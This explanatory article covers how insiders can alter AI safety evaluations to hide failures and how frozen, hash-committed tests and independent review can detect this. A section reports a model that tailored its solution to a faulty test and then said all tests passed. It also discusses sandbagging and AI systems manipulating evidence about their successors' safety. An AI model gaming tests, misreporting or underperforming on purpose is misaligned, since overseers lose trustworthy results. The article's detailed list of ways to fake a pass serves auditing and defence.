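# Insider threats to AI evaluation integrity: how evaluation rules can be changed to hide failures, and how frozen tests and independent review guard against it

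## What an AI evaluation consists of and who can change it

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model together with the rules for running it, scoring it and acting on the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable models rely on evaluations when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others test for bad behaviour such as lying. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities counts as a failure.

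Outside organisations do some of this testing, but much of it happens inside the company that wants to sell the model. Its employees write the test, run it, score it and interpret the score. An employee could therefore make a failing model pass by changing the test or the rules around it, without changing the model.

A benchmark is narrower than an evaluation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that researchers share to compare models. A metric is the rule for scoring how well an output succeeds, usually with a single number. Many evaluations contain a benchmark, but a benchmark score has no consequences by itself. The evaluation adds the conditions of the run, the threshold (the result at which a model counts as failing or as needing more safeguards) and the action that must follow.

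### One evaluation, from purpose to release decision

A fictional company has a rule that it can release a new model only if the model solves under 20% of 200 hazardous tasks, such as breaking into a server on a closed test network. A model can therefore solve at most 39 tasks and still pass.

Real companies publish enough to show who would control each step of such a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are especially informative. OpenAI's procedures may soon change, since the company was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

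Developers first define an evaluation's purpose in a threat model, which describes who might do harm with the model's help and what harm they might do. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reviews and approves threat models. The fictional company worries about attackers of modest skill and wants to know whether the model would provide the skills they lack.

Specialists then write the test items or adopt them from elsewhere. For OpenAI's biological evaluations, domain experts wrote questions across five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The choice of items affects a model's score, because one set of 200 tasks may be far harder than another even when both are labeled "hazardous".

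The next part is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A model with one attempt and no tools will generally solve fewer tasks than the same model with ten attempts and a place to run code. OpenAI commits to testing with its highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even so, it treats every result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out, and which of these is true depends largely on the engineers who set the budget.

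Engineers also run the tests and apply the scoring. In an automated benchmark, people fix the tasks, data and metric beforehand, and the test then runs without them. In other designs, people act as judges. Either way, someone has to decide how much credit a model gets for partly completing a break-in, and whether a crashed run counts as a failure by the model or is not counted as a run.

The threshold should be the simplest part of an evaluation, and at the fictional company it is, but actual frameworks define it more loosely. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but its finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold also depends on a holistic judgment of all the evidence, including doubts about the quality of the test. Anthropic says it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold.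 There are decent reasons for this looseness, since nobody knows how to write a perfect test for an ability that no model has yet shown. But it leaves outsiders without a fixed number to compare with the result.

Staff then write the report that the decision will be based on. OpenAI's testers compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks, draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. A chief executive is unlikely to read 200 transcripts, so anything staff leave out of the report may never reach the person who decides.

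OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

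Developers check these decisions to varying degrees, but their published policies provide for little checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten scored 50% or more for stating how they make go/no-go decisions. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less on having anyone whose job is to challenge management. The scores don't measure what the companies do in practice, and some companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their policies.

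The fictional company's model solved 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. It failed the test, so under the rule the company may not release it.

### The safety framework as doctrine

The 20% rule binds the company only because the company wrote it down and promised to follow it. An AI developer publishes such promises in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues describe these frameworks as corporate policies that set out how a company manages risk and why its practices keep the risk acceptable. Companies use different names for them, including preparedness framework, responsible scaling policy and frontier safety framework. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied appeared after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

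"Doctrine" is a fair word for an organisation's written rules on what it tests, what counts as failure and what must happen after a failure. Armies use the word for official teaching that directs officers but leaves them judgment in applying it. Much like an army with its doctrine, an organisation writes its own safety framework, treats it as authoritative and appoints people to interpret it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what its policy means, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their frameworks as living documents. A doctrine can therefore change when someone rewrites it or reinterprets it, but only rewriting leaves a second version to compare with the first.

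The people who can change the rules overlap with, or work closely with, those who decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process, ending with the chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic has also committed to publishing each new version with a log of the changes.

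These texts help determine which safeguards a company must use. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it judged its Astra model to have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. That finding required the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has since described, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development and deployment. It has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet the company's standards.

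*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the European law by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Laws like this enforce a company's own framework, so they give more power to whoever can edit it. If the fictional company raised its limit from 20% to 30%, its model, at 26%, would no longer violate the framework.

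### Insiders, and three reasons for the same edit

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation. The harm may be malicious, complacent or unintentional, and it may affect the integrity of data as well as its secrecy.

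Test items, score files and written thresholds fit this definition, but writing on AI security mostly concerns other assets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insider threats as the risk that privileged staff misuse, steal or maliciously modify a model. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) is also about tampering with models, but its points about executives apply to evaluations too. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal review. An insider to an evaluation may therefore be the chief executive or the engineer who maintains the scoring script. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest to evaluation tampering, because the allegations concerned cheating on a regulator's tests.

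The motives CISA gives for intentional insiders, personal gain or revenge on the employer, fit AI evaluations less well. Someone who makes a test less strict to keep a launch date may believe they are helping their employer. This harms the people who rely on the result, including the board, regulators and the public.

Many changes to evaluations are not meant to deceive anyone, so it helps to distinguish three cases. In deliberate concealment, someone knows that the model has failed and changes something to hide the failure. In drift, people under time pressure loosen standards in small steps, each for a reason, without intending to hide anything. In honest correction, someone fixes a real fault in the test.

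Deadlines and commercial pressure can both encourage drift. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days and got only four. Under the standard SecureBio follows when disclosing its working conditions, 20 days or more are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and disclosed that it had done so. An internal team under the same deadline could make the same cut and have no outside reader to disclose it to. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that work on its safety goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and it promises to try not to weaken those goals merely because it cannot meet them.

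Correcting test items is just as ordinary. Earlier reviews that Eriksson and colleagues survey found wrong labels, leaked answers and contaminated data in test sets across the field. A company that refused to correct faulty items would knowingly report wrong scores.

Now suppose that, a week after the 26% result, an engineer at the fictional company deletes 16 tasks because their success conditions are faulty. The model had solved all 16. Its score becomes 36 out of 184, or 19.6%, and it passes. (With 15 deletions it would have stood at exactly 20% and still failed.)

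An engineer could have produced the same edited file in three ways. In a correction, the engineer checked all 200 tasks and found that only these 16 gave credit for an empty answer. In drift, the launch was three days away and the engineer rechecked only the 52 tasks the model had solved, because those were causing the trouble. All 16 faults may still be real, but nobody checked the 148 tasks the model failed, where a faulty scorer may have rejected good solutions. In concealment, the engineer first worked out how many tasks had to be deleted to get a pass, then looked for reasons to delete them. The file doesn't show what the engineer was thinking, and in the second case the engineer might not be able to say clearly either.

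A safeguard that depended on proving motive would therefore seldom work. It is much easier to record what the engineer changed, when, the stated reason, and the effect on the score. Readers of that record would see that the deletions came after the result, that each removed a success, and that together they reversed the verdict. A reviewer could then ask for the same check on the other 148 tasks without accusing anyone, and an engineer who had already done that check could provide the evidence. Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that, for whole frameworks, the lack of change logs with reasons makes it hard for outsiders to tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments.

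### When the model does the cheating

Models can also compromise a test, and news about "cheating" in evaluations is often about them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models worked through 20 small coding tasks that included tests contradicting the written specification. A model could cheat by editing the test file against instructions or by tailoring its solution to the faulty test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 never edited a test, but it rewrote its solution until the contradictory test passed and then reported that all tests passed. Adding one sentence that stated the rule ended the cheating in every model. The same step would do little to stop a person from concealing a failure, because that person already knows the rule.

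A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI defines it as responding to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. If the fictional company's model had deliberately solved only 30 tasks, it would have passed an unaltered test, and no check on the test files would have caught it. Sandbagging can overlap with human tampering because, as Eriksson and colleagues note, people can program a model to underperform. An employee who did that before a safety test would be an insider falsifying the result.

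*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats AI models themselves as insiders, on the ground that they pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of human staff. Anthropic's threat models likewise include AI systems inside AI companies that could manipulate the evidence for their successors' safety. If a company lets AI agents maintain its test code, its record of changes has to cover their edits too. Unlike an AI agent, an employee may have the authority to approve an edit, rewrite the rule it breaks and sign the release, and this difference matters for every safeguard.

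## Finding the points where a failing result can be turned into a pass

The fictional company's model solved 52 of 200 hazardous tasks, and the company may release it only if it solved 39 or fewer. An insider who wants the model to pass can intervene at six points: the test items, the scoring, the elicitation, the choice among runs or model versions, the threshold and the report.

A company benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so strict scoring and poor tools work in its favour. This is the reverse of a public leaderboard, where generous scoring and good tools help a company rank higher. Outsiders may mistake the strict scoring for rigour and the poor tools for thrift.

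### Test items

In the earlier example, an engineer deleted 16 solved tasks so that the model passed with a score of 19.6%. Replacing 13 solved tasks with 13 that the model fails keeps the total at 200 and gives a score of 39 out of 200, or 19.5%. The engineer could also keep every original task and add 61 that the model can't solve, for a score of 52 out of 261, or 19.9%.

Suppose the engineer called the 16 deleted tasks "ambiguous". If ambiguity were unrelated to success, deleting them would remove about four successes and leave the score near 26%. The chance that all 16 would come from the 52 solved tasks would be about 1 in 16 billion. That doesn't prove concealment, because some faults, such as credit for empty answers, occur mostly in solved tasks. But unclear wording should confuse a model at least as often as it helps, so the engineer should explain why the list of ambiguous tasks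 includes no failed ones.

Choosing test items by their outcome can produce almost any score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally able models that each solve half of all tasks. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, measured a similar effect in real data. They saved the outputs of AI systems and rescored them under different rules, so any change in the scores came from the rules alone. One test included reading questions that the text doesn't answer. When they rescored three models in the style of the test's older edition, which had no unanswerable questions, a standard accuracy score doubled from 0.189 to 0.378.

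An old copy of the task file, the edit history or a gap in the task numbers will usually show that tasks were deleted. A reviewer should ask for the original 200 tasks, the model's result on each task that changed, and the written definition of "ambiguous". Someone who hasn't seen the results should then apply that definition to all 200. If this check supports the deletions, the company can report both 26% and 19.6% and explain the difference.

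### Scoring

Rescoring 13 successes as failures has the same effect as replacing 13 tasks. The company might have counted a break-in as complete once the model obtained an administrator's password, then decided that the model must also copy a file from the server. If the model stopped at the password in 13 of its 52 successes, its score falls to 39 and it passes. The new rule may well be a better definition of a break-in, but someone chose it after seeing which models and tasks it would affect.

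When Lu and colleagues rescored computer programs written by three coding models using stricter tests, scores fell from 0.835 to 0.768 on one set of programming problems and from 0.794 to 0.656 on another. The second drop means that about one in six of the solutions previously counted as correct no longer passed. The same proportional drop at the fictional company would leave the model with 43 solved tasks, which is still a failure. The same coding model ranked first under both the original and the stricter tests. Thresholds therefore need extra care, because a scoring change that lowers every model's score may leave the ranking intact and still move one model across a fixed limit.

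A scoring change can be traced in the scoring script, the instructions to human graders and, where a language model does the grading, that model's version and prompt. Reviewers most need the saved transcripts, because with them anyone can apply the old and new rules to the same outputs and list every task whose grade changed. Engineers sometimes describe an edit as cosmetic. Lu and colleagues prove that renaming a test's categories in both the answer key and the model's answers cannot change accuracy, so a change in accuracy shows that the edit did more than rename them.

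### Elicitation

Weak elicitation is harder to find because it can leave the tasks, the scoring and the threshold untouched. Suppose the original test gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose the model solved 52 tasks this way, 32 of them on every attempt and the other 20 on only one attempt in ten. If the engineer then changed one number in a settings file to allow a single attempt per task, the model would look less capable, solving about 34 tasks (the 32 plus a tenth of the 20), or 17% of the test.

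Small technical settings can have the same effect by accident. In one Chinese-language condition, Lu and colleagues found that a program could parse only 192 of 1,701 answers from the model Mistral-7B. When they added a setting that made the model stop writing at the right point, the share of unusable answers fell from 89% to 55%. They attribute roughly a third of the collapse to the absence of that setting. In their tests of coding models, the output format alone accounted for up to 0.84 of the first-attempt score.

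A reviewer should ask for the full settings for this model and its predecessor, since an unexplained cut in attempts or computing budget between the two is a warning sign. Bills for computing time can confirm the settings. Sorting the 148 failures by cause also helps, because a model that tried and failed is different from one that refused, crashed or ran out of budget. A test in which 60 runs ended at the time limit measures the effect of that limit as much as the model's ability. Saved outputs don't show what the model would have done with better tools, so the reviewer needs to rerun a sample of the failed tasks with a larger budget.

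### Runs and model versions

Suppose that each run draws 200 fresh tasks from a large pool, and that the model would solve 26% of the whole pool. The number it solves will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about six tasks. It will solve 39 or fewer in about 2% of runs. If the company does ten runs and reports only the lowest, the chance of a pass rises to about 18%, or nearly one in five. With 35 runs the odds are about even. (If every run used the same 200 tasks, the scores would vary less, and luck would help less.)

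Running the test ten times is good practice when the company reports every run. The ten runs cover 2,000 tasks in total, and their average would normally fall within two percentage points of 26%, which makes it more accurate than a single run selected from the ten.

A company can also choose which version of the model to test. During training, developers save many copies, and they may tune some to refuse more requests than others. If the company tests the most cautious copy and releases another, it reports an accurate score for a model it did not release.

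Job logs, computing bills and numbered output folders record runs missing from the report. A reviewer should ask for a list of every run started, including abandoned runs and why they were stopped. The list should give the exact model version used in each run, so the reviewer can compare it with the version due for release.

### The threshold

Raising the limit to 30% would let the model pass without any change to the data, but anyone with a copy of the old rule can spot the change. Reinterpreting the rule without changing its wording is harder to spot.

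One way staff can turn a failure into a pass is to reinterpret the rule to allow for sampling error. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 19.9% to 32.1% around the model's 26%. If staff decide that a model fails only when the whole interval is at or above 20%, this model passes, because the lower end is 19.9%. Another standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives 20.4% to 32.5%, and the model fails. A rule written only as "under 20%" doesn't specify whether to use an interval or which formula to calculate it with.

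Lu and colleagues faced this problem in their own analysis. They proposed a way of combining several scoring methods and tested, on two sets of translations, whether it performed about as well as the best single method. Under a tight definition of "about as well", it passed with one kind of interval and failed with another. They therefore claimed only the result under the looser definition, and disclosed that they had chosen both definitions after fixing their analysis plan.

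A reviewer should ask for the rule as it stood before the first run, including how it treated intervals and rounding. If staff had to interpret the rule, minutes and emails should show who decided, when, and whether they already knew the score.

### The report

An accurate report can still mislead if it omits some of the results. Suppose 120 of the 200 tasks involved breaking into networks, and the model solved 20 of them. The other 80 involved finding flaws in software, and it solved 32. Reporting only that "the model solved 17% of network intrusion tasks" would be accurate and would sound like a pass, but it would leave out the 40% score on software flaws.

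Wohnig and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting among the main weaknesses of AI benchmarks, along with unlimited submissions and collusion between test makers and model developers. They note that selective reporting often falls within the field's current norms. Staff who do it may therefore see it as ordinary presentation.

A reviewer can often spot the omission by comparing the number of tasks in the report with the number in the test plan, in this case 120 and 200. The reviewer should ask for one table listing every planned test, the number of tasks attempted and solved, and an explanation for any test the company cut short. The reviewer should take those numbers from the raw results, because an earlier draft may have the same gap.

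### How often new rules reverse a ranking

The main experiment by Lu and colleagues shows how often such choices change a conclusion, although it concerns rankings, not safety thresholds. They studied systems that extract relations from documents, such as who founded which company. Researchers often compare these systems' performance on relations stated within one sentence and relations spread across several, and treat the gap as evidence about the systems' abilities.

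The audit covered 498 documents. The team kept each system's predictions fixed and changed one part of the scoring at a time, such as the answer key or the confidence cut-off a prediction must meet to count. Of the 57 checks, 13 reversed the order of two systems. Ten of these reversals came from replacing each system's own cut-off with a common one, three came from revising the answer key, and none came from changing the scoring formula.

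In the clearest answer-key case, one system's gap exceeded the other's by 0.031 under the original key. Annotators had missed many true relations in that key, and a corrected version later became available. With the same predictions, the difference under the corrected key was −0.005, close enough to zero to count as a tie.

The 13 reversals aren't independent, because the same systems and the same change of cut-off recur. The team retrained the published systems itself, and its versions may differ from the originals. It recorded its analysis plan in advance (preregistration), but it treated the list of reversals as exploratory.

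Reversals occurred mostly between systems that were nearly tied. Lu and colleagues also prove that two systems can't change places if the gap between their scores is larger than the two scores' changes added together. In a pass/fail test only one score can change, so the relevant gap is its distance from the threshold, which is 13 tasks for the fictional company. A reviewer can ask for the score under every defensible scoring rule and check whether any of them changes it by that much. Rescoring saved outputs takes so little computing that the team completed 14 such audits in 47 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

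### Leaking the test

An insider can also change a result without editing anything, by giving test materials to the people who build or tune the model. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system could gain from this. They built a program called Crucible, which searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A language model graded its reports on 19 requests. It checked each report for facts from an answer key, which human assessors had written without AI help, and whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

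The team simulated two leaks. In the first, Crucible had the grader's prompts and used them to discard sentences that the grader would have marked down. Its citation score rose by 18–20%, and by as much as 33% with a further filter. Its answers usually covered less of the answer key, because filtering could only remove sentences. In the second leak, Crucible had the answer key, and its coverage of the key rose by 44–59%. With both leaks, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on all four of the study's measures.

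Dietz and colleagues don't believe that the reports became nearly perfect. They compared two reports on one topic themselves and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the citations more in the report that used the leaks. That human check was very small, and results from a later competition are more informative. Filtering with the grader's prompts raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered methods scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related task, human graders gave different methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The automatic scores no longer distinguished good methods from mediocre ones.

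The experiment has limits as evidence about insiders. It used one collection of requests, and the same language model wrote and graded Crucible's reports, which may have increased the gains. It also tested leaks that raise a score, whereas a leak in a test of dangerous abilities would more likely help developers train the model to refuse or fail the 200 tasks while keeping its underlying skills. That seems feasible, but the experiment didn't test it.

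Developers may not need the exact questions to tune a model to a test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proves in a mathematical model that a fixed, published set of tasks gives developers no incentive to improve at anything outside it. A reviewer should therefore ask who could read the tasks, the answer key and the grader's prompts, and from what date. They should also ask for the model's score on fresh tasks of the same kind, because a large gap between that score and the original one suggests that someone tuned the model to the test.

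### Llama 4 and its leaderboard version

The best-known dispute over a choice of model version concerns Meta's Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, run by LMArena, where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, quickly took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*, researchers then discovered that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", "optimized for conversationality", that differed from the version released to the public.

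Meta didn't deny this. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. The article notes in Meta's favour that the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't told the leaderboard's readers that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

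LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes for public review, promised to change its rules and said it would add the public version of Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post reproduced in the article ranked it 32nd.

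A more serious allegation remains unproven. In an unverified post, someone who claimed to be resigning from Meta accused the company of training Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* called the story a rumour. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that he attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to unfinished software at the services running the model.

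Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account agrees with what was already known about Maverick and suggests that Meta did the same on other benchmarks. It doesn't support the separate claim about training on test questions. LeCun had unusual access to the company, but he wasn't a neutral witness, because he was leaving to start his own company and, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes, was criticising Meta's AI operation broadly.

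### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A few weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem on Chatbot Arena went beyond one model. LMArena let companies test variants privately without publishing the scores, so a company could pick its best performer and not disclose the rest. The paper examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

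Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their simulations also suggested that testing many variants raises the best score, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says that Cohere's private variants during the study were part of the experiment.

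LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could use it. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that the paper's simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. LMArena estimated that a company would gain only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

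LMArena is right that a 17-point difference between identical models is ordinary noise, since each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. But a company exploits that noise when it reports only its best score. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high at first. The exact advantage depends on the number of votes, and fresh votes would gradually remove it, as LMArena says.

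Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for instance to three at a time. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena instead planned to mark its score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. That is sensible for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but a company's internal safety test has no such supply of new data. If the company reports its luckiest run and then releases the model, the error stays in the record until someone repeats the test.

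The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark of similar questions. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on the leaderboard. That objection limits the claim about Chatbot Arena, but the experiment still shows that training on data similar to a test's can greatly improve a model's score on it.

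### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created it, keeps most of the problems secret. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its own score. Readers who assumed the problems were hidden from every developer therefore lacked an important fact when they first saw the score.

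The larger concern was that OpenAI, as Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025, had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI had held back. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. He also said a contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

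Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and paying for a good benchmark is not misconduct. Difficult tests are expensive, and AI companies have the money and a legitimate use for them. But OpenAI funded a test that its own models took, and outsiders cannot check a verbal promise. A reviewer of such a test should ask who paid for it, who could read the problems and solutions and when, and what written limits applied to their use. The most useful number is the model's score on problems the funder never saw.

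## Freezing an evaluation before the result is known

A team freezes an evaluation by fixing and recording its items, scoring, procedure and threshold before it knows the result. Medical researchers do much the same when they preregister a trial. Most checks for an altered result depend on a trustworthy copy of the evaluation from before anyone knew the score. If the engineer can edit the only list of the original 200 tasks, a reviewer has no reliable list to compare the shortened one with. A team can still correct a frozen evaluation, but it records the change as an amendment.

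### What the frozen record contains

A stranger should be able to run the evaluation from the record alone and reach the same verdict. At the fictional company, the record would contain all 200 tasks, the scoring script, the version and prompt of any language model that grades answers, and every elicitation setting, such as the ten attempts per task. The team would also write down how many runs it will do, how it will combine their results, and when it will exclude a run, for instance after a crash.

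The threshold should be just as precise. A rule such as "The model fails if it solves 40 or more of the 200 tasks, with no allowance for sampling error" rules out later arguments about confidence intervals. Finally, the evaluation rules should specify what action must follow a failure and who must take it.

The team should also freeze the exact instructions and the answers the model may give. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a language model play a text adventure and declare at the end whether it had completed its quest, which could be checked against the game software. When the model could declare only "complete" or "unreachable", it made one of those two claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added the option "incomplete" and kept the game files identical, it made one of them in 7 of 40. In another comparison, adding one sentence that explained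 how to win cut false claims from 18 of 59 games to none of 58. Even with nothing changed, results were unstable across ten repeats on three of four game files, so the team should record the number of runs too. Bronder tested one player model in one game world and doesn't claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere.

Companies that rely on holistic judgment, as OpenAI and Anthropic partly do, can still freeze the score that triggers a formal review, the evidence the reviewers must consider and the names of the people who decide, even though no single number determines the decision.

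Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a prompt setting. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

### Pilot, date and deposit

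Before freezing an evaluation, the team should try the draft on a different model, such as the company's previous release. This pilot will expose many ordinary faults, including crashes, unclear instructions and a scorer that gives credit for empty answers. If the fictional company had run a pilot, it might have found its 16 faulty tasks before they could affect a release. The pilot model must not be an early copy of the model due for testing, because its score would largely reveal the result.

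The team then corrects the faults and sets a closing date before the first run on the new model. On that date it computes a hash for every file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes in one document, the manifest, and hashes that too.

Finally, it deposits that last hash with someone the authors don't control, such as an outside auditor, a regulator or a public registry. An internal audit team is a weaker choice if it answers to the same chief executive who wants the release. The recipient gets only a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the tasks, so the company can't cite secrecy as a reason to refuse.

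### How a hash commits a company to secret tasks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has publicly found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If a company deposits a file's hash today and shows the file next month, anyone can hash the file and check whether it matches.

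A plain hash can still reveal the contents of a file that is easy to guess. If the company hashes a file containing only "limit: 20%" to keep its threshold secret, a rival could hash "limit: 1%", "limit: 2%" and so on, and would find the match on the twentieth try. The same method would confirm a guess that the company had borrowed a task from a well-known hacking course.

The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the company adds to the file before hashing it. The procedure has five steps:

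1. The company generates a random 256-bit salt and keeps it secret.
2. It joins the salt to the file and hashes them together, giving the commitment C = H(salt + file), where H is the hash function and "+" means placing one after the other.
3. It deposits C.
4. After the result, it gives the reviewer the salt and the file.
5. The reviewer repeats the second step and compares the answer with C.

A rival can no longer test guesses about the file without also guessing the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The company can't use the salt to cheat, because it would have to find another salt and an altered file that together produce the same C. The company must keep the salt safe, because nobody can verify the commitment without it.

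With one hash covering all 200 tasks, the company would have to show a reviewer every task to prove that one of them was in the set. A hash tree solves this. The company gives each task its own salt and hashes each one, which produces 200 hashes. It then hashes those in pairs to get 100 new hashes, hashes the 100 in pairs to get 50, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. (When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up a level on its own.) The company deposits only the root.

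To reveal task 17, the company gives the reviewer the task, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level (at most eight hashes). The reviewer hashes task 17 with its salt, then hashes the result together with the neighbouring hash, and repeats this second step at each level up to the root. If the final hash equals the deposited root, task 17 was in the frozen set. The other 199 tasks remain secret during this check.

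This allows spot checks. Suppose an insider swapped 13 solved tasks for harder ones after the freeze. A reviewer who compared the frozen tasks with the transcripts at ten random positions would have a 50% chance of finding at least one swap, and at 30 positions the chance would be 89%. The reviewer has to choose the positions, and should do so only after the run.

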